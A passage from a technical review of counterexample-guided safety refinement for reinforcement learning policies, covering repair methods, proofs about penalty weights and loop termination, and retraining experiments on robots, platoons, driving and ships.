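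The test has a weakness because it compares each action with the sub-policy's own average performance. Once the sub-policy always waits and its critic has learned the result, the critic's estimate is 4 and waiting has an advantage of 0, even though the original policy still needs that correction. Random exploration and critic errors presumably leave enough positive advantages for the update to work, since the update removed most violations in the experiments. Gangopadhyay and colleagues updated the original policy 25 times for the walking robots, 10 times for the platoon and 40 times for the ant.

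### The second stage: stopping in a safe place

The second stage trains the updated network directly on the remaining counterexamples. Each run starts from the saddle state, which in the 2023 paper is the last state before the violation. The reward depends on the margin:

- While the margin is clearly positive, the agents receive the task reward.
- When the margin is close to zero, they receive a fixed positive reward, δ.
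- When the margin is negative, they receive only the penalty β(φ − t).

The task reward stops counting once the agents come close to a violation, because the aim is now to find a safe place. The first stage uses a separate sub-policy because a safe route to the goal may be very different from the original route. The second stage does not use one because it searches for a safe trajectory as close to the original as possible. Training starts from the updated network and clips each change, which is meant to keep the new policy close to that network.

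In the grid's second counterexample, A1 starts at (4,0) and A2 at (5,0). After three steps, A1 is at (3,2), directly below the fire, and A2 is behind it at (4,2). In the original trajectory, A1 then enters the fire and A2 moves up to (3,2). In the refined trajectory, A1 stays at (3,2) and A2 at (4,2) until time runs out. A2 has to stop too, or it would run into A1. Both agents could also have stayed at their starting positions, but that would have changed more of the original trajectory.

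This repair requires the shared network to choose different actions on the same tile. A1 must move up when it reaches (4,2) at step 2, and A2 must wait there from step 3. The network can do both only if its input distinguishes the two cases, for example by including the other agent's position. If the input were only the acting agent's coordinates, the network would have to treat A1 and A2 alike.

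Gangopadhyay and colleagues use A1's decision at (3,2) to explain why the second stage needs a new critic. They calculate the value of going up, through the fire and on to the goal, as −3 + 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7, and the value of waiting six times as −10. Both sums contain errors. The +3 matches none of the listed rewards, and without it going up is worth 4, while six waits at −2 each come to −12.

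| Action at (3,2) | Task reward, as printed | Task reward, recalculated | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up into the fire | 7 | 4 | −5β on entering the fire |
| Wait six times | −10 | −12 | 6δ |

The conclusion holds with either set of numbers. The old policy always goes up from this state, so a critic trained on its task reward estimates a return of 7. Waiting, the safe action, then has an advantage of −10 − 7 = −17, so training would make it even less likely.

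The safety critic reverses this. The grid defines the margin as the reward plus 2. Waiting has a reward of −2, so its margin is 0 and it earns δ each time, or 6δ for six waits. While the policy still goes up, the critic's estimate reflects the penalty for the fire, so waiting has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. The first stage uses the sub-policy's critic for a similar reason, since the original critic has learned nothing about the penalties.

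Stopping at the last moment works in a grid, but not for a vehicle with momentum. Kresse and colleagues call the states from which a violation is eventually unavoidable the "losing set". If one car is approaching another too fast to stop, the last state before the collision is in the losing set, and training from that state cannot find a safe action. In the first stage, the cars may still learn to brake in time because training begins at the start of the run. However, a starting state that is safe for the moment but already in the losing set fits none of the three classes.

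Kresse and colleagues handle this with an algorithm that searches for safe actions from the failing state and, if there are none, moves back one step and searches again. In the car-following task with the widest range of starting gaps, the search had to cover at least 11 steps. A second stage for platoons may therefore need to begin training well before the saddle state.

### Repairing a safety critic along with the policy

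In the first stage, the critic learns from a sum of task rewards and penalties, so a large enough reward can outweigh a violation. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose keeping the two separate. Their method, for a single agent whose actions have predictable outcomes, uses a safety critic that predicts the smallest safety margin on the trajectory ahead, regardless of reward.

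Using the actual margin would require a new simulation to check every change in the policy's weights. Calculating the gradient also means passing through the same network once for every time step, which can make the gradient grow uncontrollably. The safety critic avoids both problems, but its predictions may be wrong. Boetius and Leue therefore repair the critic and the policy together:

1. Train the critic until it predicts a negative margin for every known counterexample that still causes a violation.
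2. Train the policy to earn the highest return it can while the critic predicts a margin of at least 0 for all the known counterexamples.
3. Run the new policy from those starts, and return to the first step if any run still breaks the specification.

Once retraining has eliminated the known counterexamples, a verifier or a search looks for new ones and adds them to the set. If a verifier that can find every kind of violation finds none, the policy is safe. But the procedure may never reach that point. Suppose a car crashes when it passes an obstacle on the left. The critic learns to predict this, and the policy switches to passing on the right, where the car also crashes. As the critic trains on the new crash, it may stop predicting the first one, so the policy can switch back to the left and repeat the cycle. To prevent this, Boetius and Leue suggest keeping earlier unsafe trajectories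 in the critic's training data.

The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works. As the paper defines it, the critic takes only a state as input, so its prediction for a given starting state does not change when the policy's weights change, and the second step has no gradient to follow. A critic that also took the agent's action as input could provide one.

### Training offline on probabilistic counterexamples

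The methods described so far let agents break the rules during retraining, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real vehicle. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) try to reduce violations while a single agent is still learning. Their agent alternates between exploring its real environment and practising offline in small models of the situations that led to violations.

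During exploration, a statistical test estimates the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state. If this appears to exceed a chosen limit, exploration stops and the algorithm builds a simplified model from the recorded runs. The model groups similar positions into boxes and labels a box unsafe if it contains any known unsafe position. This may mislabel some safe positions, but the algorithm limits their share. In one case, the grouping reduced a grid of 3,200 states to a model with 30.

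A counterexample is a small part of the model in which the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds the limit. An optimiser finds the smallest such part, and the algorithm then excludes some of its actions to obtain a different one. The agent practises in each part by replaying recorded moves that fit the model's transitions. If a replay reaches an unsafe state, the agent receives a penalty, which lowers the estimated value of the actions that led there. Those actions remain available when the agent resumes exploring. Each offline phase used between 6 and 21 counterexamples on average, and each took between 0.08 and 3.9 seconds to find.

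Ji and Filieri compared the method with ordinary Q-learning, using a neural network in the two tasks with continuous positions. The figures cover the whole learning period, and the table also shows the reduction in violations calculated from the safety rates.

| Task | Safe, ordinary | Safe, with counterexamples | Fall in violations | Reward, ordinary | Reward, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
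| Grid, discrete | 29.9% | 57.2% | 39% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 33.9% | 44.3% | 16% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Grid, continuous | 54.8% | 68.7% | 31% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mars rover | 68.1% | 77.5% | 29% | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Their main result is an average relative increase of 40.3 per cent in the safety rate over ordinary learning. In the abstract they describe this as a reduction in violations, but violations fell by an average of about 29 per cent. The discrete grid raises the 40.3 per cent average considerably, because its safety rate nearly doubled from a low starting point. The safety rate was also 29.1 per cent higher on average than with an earlier method that changes the reward to encourage safe behaviour, although that comparison covers only the discrete grid and the frozen lake.

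The agent's reward rose slightly in three of the tasks and fell by about 9 per cent for the Mars rover. Ji and Filieri suggest that safer exploration may be less speculative and therefore slower to find the best policy.

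## What has been proved about refinement

Gangopadhyay and colleagues support their algorithm with two propositions about teams. One concerns the task reward of a corrected trajectory, and the other gives a penalty weight above which each update should make the team safer. Neither proposition establishes whether repeated rounds of testing and retraining must eventually end. All the proofs on that question are about single networks or single policies.

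### Whether a corrected trajectory earns less

The first proposition is that a corrected trajectory earns no more task reward than the failing trajectory it replaces. The proof assumes that the old policy earns the optimal reward on every trajectory. At the saddle state, the old policy picks an action that leads to the violation, and the refined policy picks another. Since the old policy is optimal, no other action can have a higher expected return, whatever choices follow it.

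The proposition follows easily from the assumption of optimal behaviour, but that assumption is doubtful for many counterexamples, because they come from starts that the team seldom met in training. A robot that falls and drops the package, for example, might well have earned more by staying upright. The pendulum in the 2021 single-agent study is a clear exception to the proposition. Its only safety condition was that the return stay above −300, so every successful correction raised the return.

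The assumption also fails in the small grid with the burning tile. Agent A2's original route through the fire earns 4, but going up at once would earn 6. If A1 waits one step and lets A2 go up first, the agents avoid both the fire and a collision. A2 then earns 6, A1's reward falls from 6 to 4, and the team's total stays at 10.

Correcting a real team's policy could therefore raise or lower its reward. Even when the old policy is optimal, the proposition doesn't limit how much reward the team could lose.

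### The bound on the penalty weight

The second proposition is that safety rises with every update if the penalty weight β satisfies

β > r / −(φ − h)

at each violation, where r is the task reward, φ is the negative safety margin and h is the time step. The derivation has four steps:

1. Start from an identity that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, also use. A new policy's expected return equals the old policy's return plus the discounted advantages of the new policy's actions, with the old policy as the baseline.
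2. Begin the sum at the saddle state. Each advantage is a reward plus the change in estimated value from one state to the next, so the estimates for all the intermediate states cancel. This leaves the new return from the saddle state minus the old one.
3. Write the old return as a sum of terms r + β(φ − h), which combine task rewards and penalties.
4. Assume that the new return is positive. The difference is then positive if every term in the old return is negative, and r + β(φ − h) < 0 rearranges to the bound.

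For a reward of 2 and a margin of −0.5, β must exceed 2 / 0.5 = 4 at step 0. The penalty grows with time, so at step 3 β only needs to exceed 2 / 3.5, or about 0.57.

The fourth step of the proof has a gap. The penalty applies only at violations, so the old trajectory can still collect reward at its safe steps. For example, with β = 5, which satisfies the bound, the violation at step 0 is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. If the old trajectory then recovers and earns 10 at the goal, its return is 9.5 without discounting. A corrected trajectory that stops safely and earns 3 has a positive return, as the proof requires, but its return is 6.5 lower. β would have to exceed 18 to reverse this, so a valid bound has to compare the returns of whole trajectories.

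In the grid, the bound does not rule out any value of β. A2 receives a reward of −3 for entering the fire and −1 for each collision before the goal, so the right-hand side is always negative and even β = 0 satisfies the bound. With β = 0, however, A2 earns the most reward by colliding with A1.

The assumption that the corrected return is positive can fail too. Gangopadhyay and colleagues argue that a corrected trajectory either reaches the goal or earns the fixed reward δ for staying safe. But the grid allows ten steps, and an agent that needs all ten, including two waits, reaches the goal with a return of −1. That would still be an improvement if the failing trajectory had a return of −5, so the proof needs only that the new return be higher than the old one.

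### What "safety" means in the proposition

The "safety" that rises is the expected return with penalties included, so it can rise without violations becoming fewer or shallower. For example, with β = 5, deepening a violation at step 0 from −0.5 to −0.6 increases the penalty by 0.5. If the same change increases the task reward by 2, "safety" rises by 1.5. This can happen only in the first stage of retraining, because the second stage gives no task reward at a violation.

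The proof also measures this return only from the saddle states of known counterexamples. Suppose a team fails from 4 of 100 possible starts, and an update corrects all 4 but causes failures from 5 others. The measured safety rises, even though the team now fails from 5 starts instead of 4. Schulman and colleagues state that a general guarantee would require a non-negative expected advantage at every state. They add that estimation and approximation errors will typically make it negative at some states.

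Even for the known counterexamples, the argument shows only that a successful correction scores higher than the failure. It assumes that the new policy reaches the goal or a safe place, so it does not show that any particular update achieves this. The proposition is best read as advice to make β large enough, when designing the reward, that violating the specification does not increase the total reward.

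The penalty grows with time, so an agent that cannot avoid one brief violation loses less by committing it early. Discounting weakens this effect but does not remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalty keeps growing until about step 99. The same incentive does not apply to a violation that lasts until the end of the run, because starting it earlier adds more penalised steps.

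Letting β vary with time can remove the preference. If β is always 1.1 times the bound, the penalty in the example with a reward of 2 is 2.2 at every step. However, it is also 2.2 for every margin, so a near miss receives the same penalty as a severe crash.

### The condition for a team

Gangopadhyay and colleagues derive the bound for one agent, then extend it to teams, provided each agent's probability ratio stays between 1 − α/M and 1 + α/M. M is the number of agents, and α limits how far the whole team's policy may move in one update. They take this condition from an earlier version of *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022).

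The limit is divided by M because every agent's environment includes its teammates. If three agents each make their chosen action 1.2 times as likely, their joint action becomes 1.2³ = 1.73 times as likely. With 27 agents, the factor is about 137. Dividing the limit keeps the factor below 1.23 for a team of any size, but slows each agent's correction. The table assumes α = 0.2 and an agent that must raise its probability of braking from 0.10 to 0.80. The upper limit on the ratio for braking determines how fast that probability can rise until it passes 0.50. After that, the lower limit on the ratio for not braking determines the speed.

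| Agents | Allowed ratio for each agent | Fewest updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 to 1.200 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.933 to 1.067 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.980 to 1.020 | 127 |
| 27 | 0.993 to 1.007 | 342 |

The first stage of retraining does not enforce this condition. The condition concerns the ratio of a policy after an update to the same policy before it, but the first stage clips the ratio between the original policy and the sub-policy. In the braking example for the single-agent update, that clipping lets a probability rise from 0.10 to 0.96, which is 9.6 times its value before the update. The second stage uses the ratio in the condition.

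Ordinary clipping does not strictly limit the ratios either. In a StarCraft task with five agents, Sun and colleagues found that ratios could exceed 1.2 with a clipping range of 0.1 and reach 1.6 with a range of 0.3. The ratios spread further as training made more passes over the same data.

There is a more basic problem with the theorem behind the condition. Let D be the total change in all the agents' policies, where each agent's change is half the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities, averaged over states. Sun and colleagues prove that the improvement in an agent's expected return is at least

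[S − 2MγξD / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ),

where S is the predicted gain from all the agents' changes, γ is the discount factor and ξ is the largest possible size of an advantage. By these definitions, S cannot exceed 2ξD. For three agents and a discount factor of 0.99, the amount subtracted is 594ξD. The lower bound is therefore negative for any update that changes the policies, and making the update smaller doesn't help, because both quantities shrink in proportion. With these constants, the theorem limits how much an update can harm an agent's return but never guarantees an improvement.

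The single-agent theorem of Schulman and colleagues does allow a guarantee, because the amount it subtracts shrinks with the square of the policy change. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee is possible only if the policy changes by less than about 0.005 at every state, or half a percentage point when there are two actions. They note that following the theory exactly would make the steps very small, and their practical algorithm uses a looser limit.

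Sun and colleagues' experiments support keeping changes small. On four StarCraft maps, a clipping range of 0.1 gave higher returns than wider ranges. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. A range of 0.01 was too small for effective learning with five and eight agents. The StarCraft agents share one team reward, whereas Gangopadhyay and colleagues' agents have individual rewards. The StarCraft experiments also include no safety specification.

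### Whether the repair loop must end

Correcting one set of counterexamples can create others, so an engineer may have to repeat the search and retraining many times. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse this loop for single networks that map an input to an output. In each round, the algorithm finds the best-performing weights that satisfy the specification on all known counterexamples. A verifier then looks for the input that most violates the specification and adds it to the known counterexamples. The loop ends when no violation remains.

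If the loop ends, the repaired network is optimal. Each round imposes only some of the specification's constraints, so its solution performs at least as well as any network that satisfies all of them. If that solution also satisfies the remaining constraints, no safe network can perform better. This result about lost performance is more useful than Gangopadhyay and colleagues' first proposition because it does not require the original network to be optimal. It holds only if each round finds the best weights, or at least a local optimum, which ordinary gradient training does not guarantee.

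Whether the loop must end depends on the model, the set of inputs and the kind of counterexample:

| Model | Inputs | Counterexample added | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded region with flat sides | Worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | A range for each input | Worst | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst | Not always |
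| Any, even linear | Even if bounded | Any violation | Not always |

The two positive results hold for specifications that are linear in the model's output. A linear model's worst violation occurs at a corner of the input region. Once a corner is in the set of counterexamples, the repaired model cannot violate the specification there again. A region defined by ranges on six inputs has 2⁶ = 64 corners, so the loop ends within 65 rounds. The same argument works for a single neuron, because its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases. The proof does not apply to a full network, because its worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change.

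With unbounded inputs, the refinement loop can run forever. Boetius and colleagues construct a network with one weight, θ, that violates its specification at every input x ≥ θ. Each repair must raise θ to at least 1 above the last counterexample. Starting from 0, the weight can go to 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a new violation each time. A safe solution exists at θ = −1, but the performance measure favours non-negative weights, so the loop moves away from it.

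The last row of the table is the most relevant to methods based on simulation. Consider the model θ − x, whose output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, with θ kept as close to 0 as possible. The worst counterexample is x = 1, and adding it gives the correct answer, θ = 1, in one repair. A verifier that stops at the first violation it finds could instead return these inputs:

| Round | Counterexample x | Repaired θ |
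|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.490 |

The weight rises in every round but never exceeds 0.5, so the model remains unsafe for half of its inputs. Bayesian optimisation searches for low margins but is not guaranteed to find the lowest, so it does not rule out such a sequence.

This sequence is a worst case, and Boetius and colleagues found no sign of the problem when they repaired 34 aircraft collision-avoidance networks and ran 50 repairs of an image classifier. Stopping at the first counterexample often required more rounds than finding the worst one, but usually took less time overall. Repairing the image classifier was considerably faster when they began with a fast search that could miss violations and switched to a verifier once the search found nothing more.

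In reinforcement learning, each action changes the inputs that follow. Boetius and Leue adapt the refinement loop to a single agent by treating the starting state as the input, but they have no proof that the loop ends. No published proof covers the loop for a team of agents that shares a neural network.

### A general theory of policy refinement

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Data-Driven Policy Refinement* (Baheri, 2023) claims that refinement converges to a safe policy. Its loop alternates between a Bayesian search for violations and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function and updates a single policy. The paper contains five theorems and no experiments.

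The convergence proof assumes that no update lowers the safety margin, which is the hardest part to establish. Even if this holds, the policy may never become safe. For example, a margin that goes from −1 to −0.75, −0.67 and −0.625 rises each time, but if it continues in the same way it approaches −0.5 and the policy stays unsafe. Boetius and colleagues' linear example behaves this way. Baheri also requires the set of possible weights to be closed and bounded and the margin to be continuous, but these conditions ensure only that some limit exists. The printed update rule also minimises a reward that is high for safe trajectories, when it should presumably maximise it.

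The other four theorems add little:

- **Lower bound on the margin.** The bound falls with every round. If the margin starts at −0.5 and each update can change it by at most 0.2, the guarantee after ten updates is only −2.5. The proof already assumes that the margin never falls, which would guarantee −0.5.
- **Performance on new data.** The bound requires independent samples, whereas Bayesian optimisation chooses each test using the results of earlier ones. It also concerns reward, not violations.
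- **Speed of convergence.** The rate depends on a function that Baheri assumes and does not derive.
- **Errors in the simulator.** If the simulator differs from reality by at most ε, the expected reward supposedly differs by at most ε as well. But small errors can accumulate. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for 100 steps, and the simulator omits a 1 per cent chance after each step that the run ends. The simulated return is 100 and the real one about 63.

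### A loop that does end

Kresse and colleagues obtain a guarantee by restricting their single controller to a finite number of cells and actions. Their algorithm turns each repair into a constraint that it keeps in later rounds, so a new repair cannot undo an old one. They prove that the procedure always terminates for a finite time limit, and that any controller it certifies is safe for the stated period. If the algorithm tries every available action, it will also find a repair whenever there is one that the verifier's approximate model can confirm.

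The procedure may still return "unknown", either because no safe repair exists or because the model is too coarse to confirm one. Kresse and colleagues point out that methods that fine-tune a neural network are not guaranteed to terminate. Extending their proof to a platoon would require constraints on combinations of the cars' actions and would run into the same growth in joint states that limits model checking.

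## Controlled retraining experiments

The published proofs do not establish how well retraining works in practice, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Gangopadhyay and colleagues provide the direct evidence for multi-agent teams. They used counterexamples to refine the policies of the walking robots, the platoon and the ant. Almost all the known violations disappeared, but the experiments do not show which part of the method removed them. Single-agent studies vary fewer things at once, which helps to separate the causes.

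### Three teams before and after refinement

The table gives the number of counterexamples at each point. A dash marks a specification with none left for the second stage.

| Team | Specification | Before | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | Local | 133 | 6 | 0 |
| Walking robots | Mutual | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Walking robots | Global | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Walking robots | All | 156 | 8 | 0 |
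| Platoon | Local | 25 | 0 | – |
| Platoon | Mutual | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Platoon | Global | 21 | 0 | – |
| Platoon | All | 96 | 5 | 0 |
| Ant | Local | 115 | 10 | 0 |
| Ant | Global | 70 | 22 | 10 |
| Ant | All | 185 | 32 | 10 |

The first stage, which looks for a safe route to the goal, corrected 392 of the 437 counterexamples, or 90 per cent. The second stage, which teaches the agents to stop somewhere safe, corrected 35 more. The remaining ten are the ant's irrecoverable starts, which no retraining could correct. The first stage left 17 per cent of the ant's counterexamples uncorrected, compared with about 5 per cent for each of the other teams. The ant's experiment took 4 million training steps, compared with 45,000 for the walking robots and 18,000 for the platoon.

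A refined policy can correct a counterexample without completing the task. In the refined trajectory that Gangopadhyay and colleagues illustrate from the second stage, the walking robots balance the package but stand still.

The experiments also compared three policies for each team. Policy A learned from scratch, with penalties and the counterexamples but without the penalty weight β. Policy B came from the 2021 single-agent update, which penalises only the specification that a counterexample broke, fixes every advantage at 1 and has no second stage. Policy C came from the full method. On all three teams, C corrected the largest share of counterexamples, while A corrected the smallest and took the longest to train. B and C had similar training times.

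This supports the full method over the 2021 update, but B and C differ in three ways, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered. Gangopadhyay and colleagues attribute A's poor result to the missing weight, although A also had to relearn the whole task. No policy in the comparison received the same amount of extra training on ordinary starts, so some of the improvement could come from further training of any kind.

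The new search for failures covered only the walking robots and found only positive margins in 200 runs. The published counts for the platoon and the ant cover only counterexamples that were already known. In the printed settings, the robots' body angle can start anywhere from 0 to 2π, but the local rule requires an angle above 0.2. A robot that starts at 0.1 has therefore already broken the rule, which would make about 3 per cent of the starting angles irrecoverable for each robot. The results include no irrecoverable starts for this team, so the printed rule or range probably differs from the one used in the experiment.

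Gangopadhyay and colleagues also test a platoon of only three cars and do not report how the counts vary across repeated training runs. The most important omission for the question of lost reward is a table of returns for the refined teams. They plot rewards during training and note that the sub-policies ended at or below the original policies' level, but a sub-policy only supplies corrections, so its return does not show how well the refined team performs its task.

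### Penalties alone, counterexamples alone, and both

The earlier single-agent study by Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta has a more informative comparison. They trained four policies for each task and searched each one for failures. The first learned from scratch with a penalty for violations. The second did the same on counterexamples only, and is the same as the sub-policy used for refinement. The third did the same on ordinary data and counterexamples together. The fourth was the original policy after refinement.

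| Task | Original (average) | Penalty only | Counterexamples only | Ordinary data and counterexamples | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 174 | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 in the table, 0 in the text |
| Two-legged walker | 41 | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 41 | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

The penalty alone did not help. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta explain that during training this policy never encountered the varied conditions used in the search, such as longer poles or stronger pushes. Without those conditions, the penalized event did not occur, so the agent could not learn from the penalty.

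Adding counterexamples to ordinary training, with the same penalty, removed every failure on two tasks and most on the lunar lander. This is the best evidence in the study that the counterexamples themselves matter. The walker is an exception, with 41 failures against 45. Training on counterexamples alone raised the walker's failures from 41 under the original policy to 145, because the new policy never learned to handle the situations in which the original had been safe.

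Refinement did better than full retraining on the walker and the lander, and used fewer steps on every task:

| Task | Full retraining with counterexamples | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 1,000,000 | 230,000 |
| Pendulum | 1,800,000 | 870,000 |
| Two-legged walker | 8,000,000 | 2,820,000 |
| Lunar lander | 1,200,000 | 420,000 |

Neither column includes the training of the original policy, which is fair because both methods need an existing policy in which to search for counterexamples. Most of the steps for refinement went into training the sub-policy. Updating the original network took 80,000 steps for the cart and 20,000 for each of the other tasks.

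The study supports a claim of success on three of its four tasks, but the pendulum result is unclear. According to the text, 200 further search runs found no counterexamples for the refined policies, but the table lists 89 for the pendulum. If the table is right, refinement failed on this task, since the original policy averaged 80. The same row also lists 89 for the policy with only a penalty, which suggests, but does not prove, a copying error.

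The comparison gives one count for each policy and no returns. It also lacks a policy whose original training continued for as many steps as refinement used.

### Extra training without the counterexamples

*VESPA* includes that control. Its policies are decision trees. The verifier calculates reachable sets as boxes and cuts each box along the tree's boundaries so that a single action applies to each piece. If a piece leaves the safe region, the method traces it back along its recorded actions to an earlier region from which the agent may still recover. In the cart-pole balancing task, it goes back ten steps.

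Half of the new training episodes start in these earlier regions, and half start normally so that the policy does not forget what it already does well. In the control, every episode starts normally. Everything else is the same, including the training settings, random seeds, penalties and the verifier check that determines whether each retrained tree replaces the current one. Any difference in results should come from the counterexample starts.

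The cart must keep the pole up for 200 steps, and *VESPA* measures how many of those steps the verifier can prove safe. In the second task, an underpowered car in a valley must rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. The verifier checks whether the car reaches the top from every starting position.

| Measure | Before | With counterexample starts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
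| Cart: steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart: return, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Car: share of starts proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Car: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Car: return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On the cart task, the control gained 21.4 proved steps and the full method 28.9. The control therefore achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain without counterexample starts, through further training with a penalty and the verifier's selection of the better trees. Counterexamples mainly sped up progress. The full method reached an average of 85.1 steps after two rounds, while the control needed ten.

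The final figures are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexample starts and 26 of the 48 without. The real difference could be larger or smaller than 7.5 steps. The paired results after three rounds are more convincing. Both runs in each pair started from the same tree with the same random seed, and the full method was ahead in 26 pairs and behind in 5. By the end, it was ahead in 14 and behind in 2, and the other 32 were equal or impossible to rank. The verifier did not prove the cart safe for all 200 steps in any run.

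The cart's return fell by 73 points with counterexample starts and by 19 without them. The median return with them was still 492, so most of the loss came from a minority of trees that became much worse. *VESPA* suggests that the return probably fell because retraining episodes stop at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. The control has the same limit, so this does not fully explain the difference between the two drops. Episodes that start from a counterexample region are shorter still, because they run only for the steps that remain.

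Spurious counterexamples could also contribute. To test for them, *VESPA* split the part of the starting region that led to the first reported violation into 16 smaller boxes and checked each separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every small box passed the step at which the larger one had failed, so the violation reported at that step came from the coarseness of the larger box. *VESPA* concludes that such errors did not impair retraining, because the number of proved steps rose, but this increase does not show whether the errors lowered the return.

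The car's return rose with both methods. Its specification and its task are both to reach the goal, so safety and reward do not conflict. The verifier was also more accurate here. In a separate check with larger starting regions, 98.6 per cent of the regions without a proof contained a real run that missed the goal.

The full method's advantage of 53 proofs to the control's 46 is uncertain. Both methods succeeded in 42 pairs, only the full method in 11, and only the control in 4. If the counterexample starts made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 per cent of the time, assuming independent pairs. The pairs are not fully independent, since several share an original tree. Counterexample starts did appear to save time. In the pairs where both methods succeeded, the full method took an average of 2.2 rounds and the control 2.7.

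*VESPA* also gives an extreme example of a failure that ordinary testing would miss. The verifier examined six trees with nearly perfect returns on the cart task and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For one tree, the proof stopped after 27 steps. Another failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding one of these failures. This tree had not been refined. It came from VIPER, which fits a decision tree to a trained network's decisions.

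### When the agent repeats its mistake

Starting retraining from the right state may not be enough. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrained a driving policy in which one network controls many simulated cars, each with its own destination. The original network had trained for 100 billion steps, counting each car's steps separately. Each retraining method then received 1 billion more steps, including any spent searching for corrections, and ran with three random seeds.

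Tests used 1,000 recorded traffic situations with many interactions, each run with eight kinds of surrounding traffic. A drive scores zero if the car misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane keeping. The original network scored 58.5 out of 100. It scored 58.7 after continued training, and 58.5 after training with episodes restarted 0.8 seconds before each failure.

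Most of the remaining failures were timeouts, in which a car waited for a gap in the traffic until its time ran out. When restarted just before the deadline, the car had too little time to do anything else. Wei and colleagues therefore restart from an earlier point and change how the car drives. The network takes preferences as input, such as the importance of safety and the target speed, so the same network can produce cautious or aggressive driving.

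The method uses the critic to choose where to restart. It finds the highest estimated return among the states stored in the six seconds before the failure, then picks the latest state whose estimate is at least halfway from the estimate at failure to that maximum. If the maximum is 8 and the estimate at failure is 2, the restart is the latest stored state with an estimate of 5 or more. From there the car tries five driving styles. A retry is acceptable only if the car completes its task safely and, compared with a replay in the original style, no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident. The method runs the best retry again with fresh randomness and, if it still succeeds, trains the network to imitate it when driving normally. Of the restarts searched, 41 per cent led to an acceptable retry, and 88 per cent of those passed the second run.

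The full method scored 66.6. When the retries kept the original style, the score fell to 59.8, even though the method still used the critic to choose the restarts. Always restarting one second before the failure gave 62.8, and always restarting three seconds before it gave 65.2. Replacing imitation with ordinary reward-based updates on the same successful retries gave 61.4.

These results are consistent with those of *VESPA* if the agents failed for different reasons. The trees may have had too little training in rare states, which new starting states can provide. Wei and colleagues' network had encountered similar traffic many times and had converged on waiting, so it needed training examples in which an alternative succeeded. In the first stage of the 2023 team method, that alternative comes from a sub-policy with random initial weights, which does not inherit the original team's learned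 behavior.

In another control, Wei and colleagues tested whether the failures were needed. They trained the network to imitate its own aggressive style everywhere, without searching for failures or checking the results.

| Retraining | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 3.75% |
| Ordinary training continued | 58.7 | 2.17% |
| Aggressive style imitated everywhere | 65.4 | 4.46% |
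| Full method | 66.6 | 2.57% |

Simply making the car more assertive achieved most of the increase in score but caused more collisions. Targeting failures and checking the corrections gave a similar score with far fewer collisions. Continued ordinary training was slightly safer than the full method. However, when the cars drove in their aggressive style, the full method was safer, with an at-fault collision rate of 1.92 per cent, compared with 3.12 per cent after continued training.

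### Ships that follow the rules but miss the goal

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured loss of task performance. It trained a ship from scratch, so it tests training on counterexamples rather than repair. The experiment simulated two vessels on the open sea, one of which learns to reach a goal while obeying the international collision regulations. If that vessel is on course for a collision and has to give way, it must change direction detectably and resolve the danger within set times.

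Each training round includes a search for movements of the other vessel that make the learner break a rule. The other vessel must itself follow the rules, so that the learner is responsible for any violation. New scenarios go into a pool of 1,024, replacing the oldest, and the learner trains on random draws from this pool. Müller and colleagues compared three search algorithms with a control in which the other vessel moved at random. They ran each of the four versions with ten random seeds, using the training settings that worked best for the control.

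A ship can satisfy the regulations without doing anything if no rule applies to it, so the table separates compliance in encounters from violations across all scenarios. Each range in the table covers the averages for the three search algorithms.

| Test scenarios | Measure | Trained on random movements | Trained on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
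| Ordinary | Had to give way | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Ordinary | Complied when it had to give way | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Ordinary | Violated a rule, all scenarios | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Adversarial | Complied when it had to give way | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
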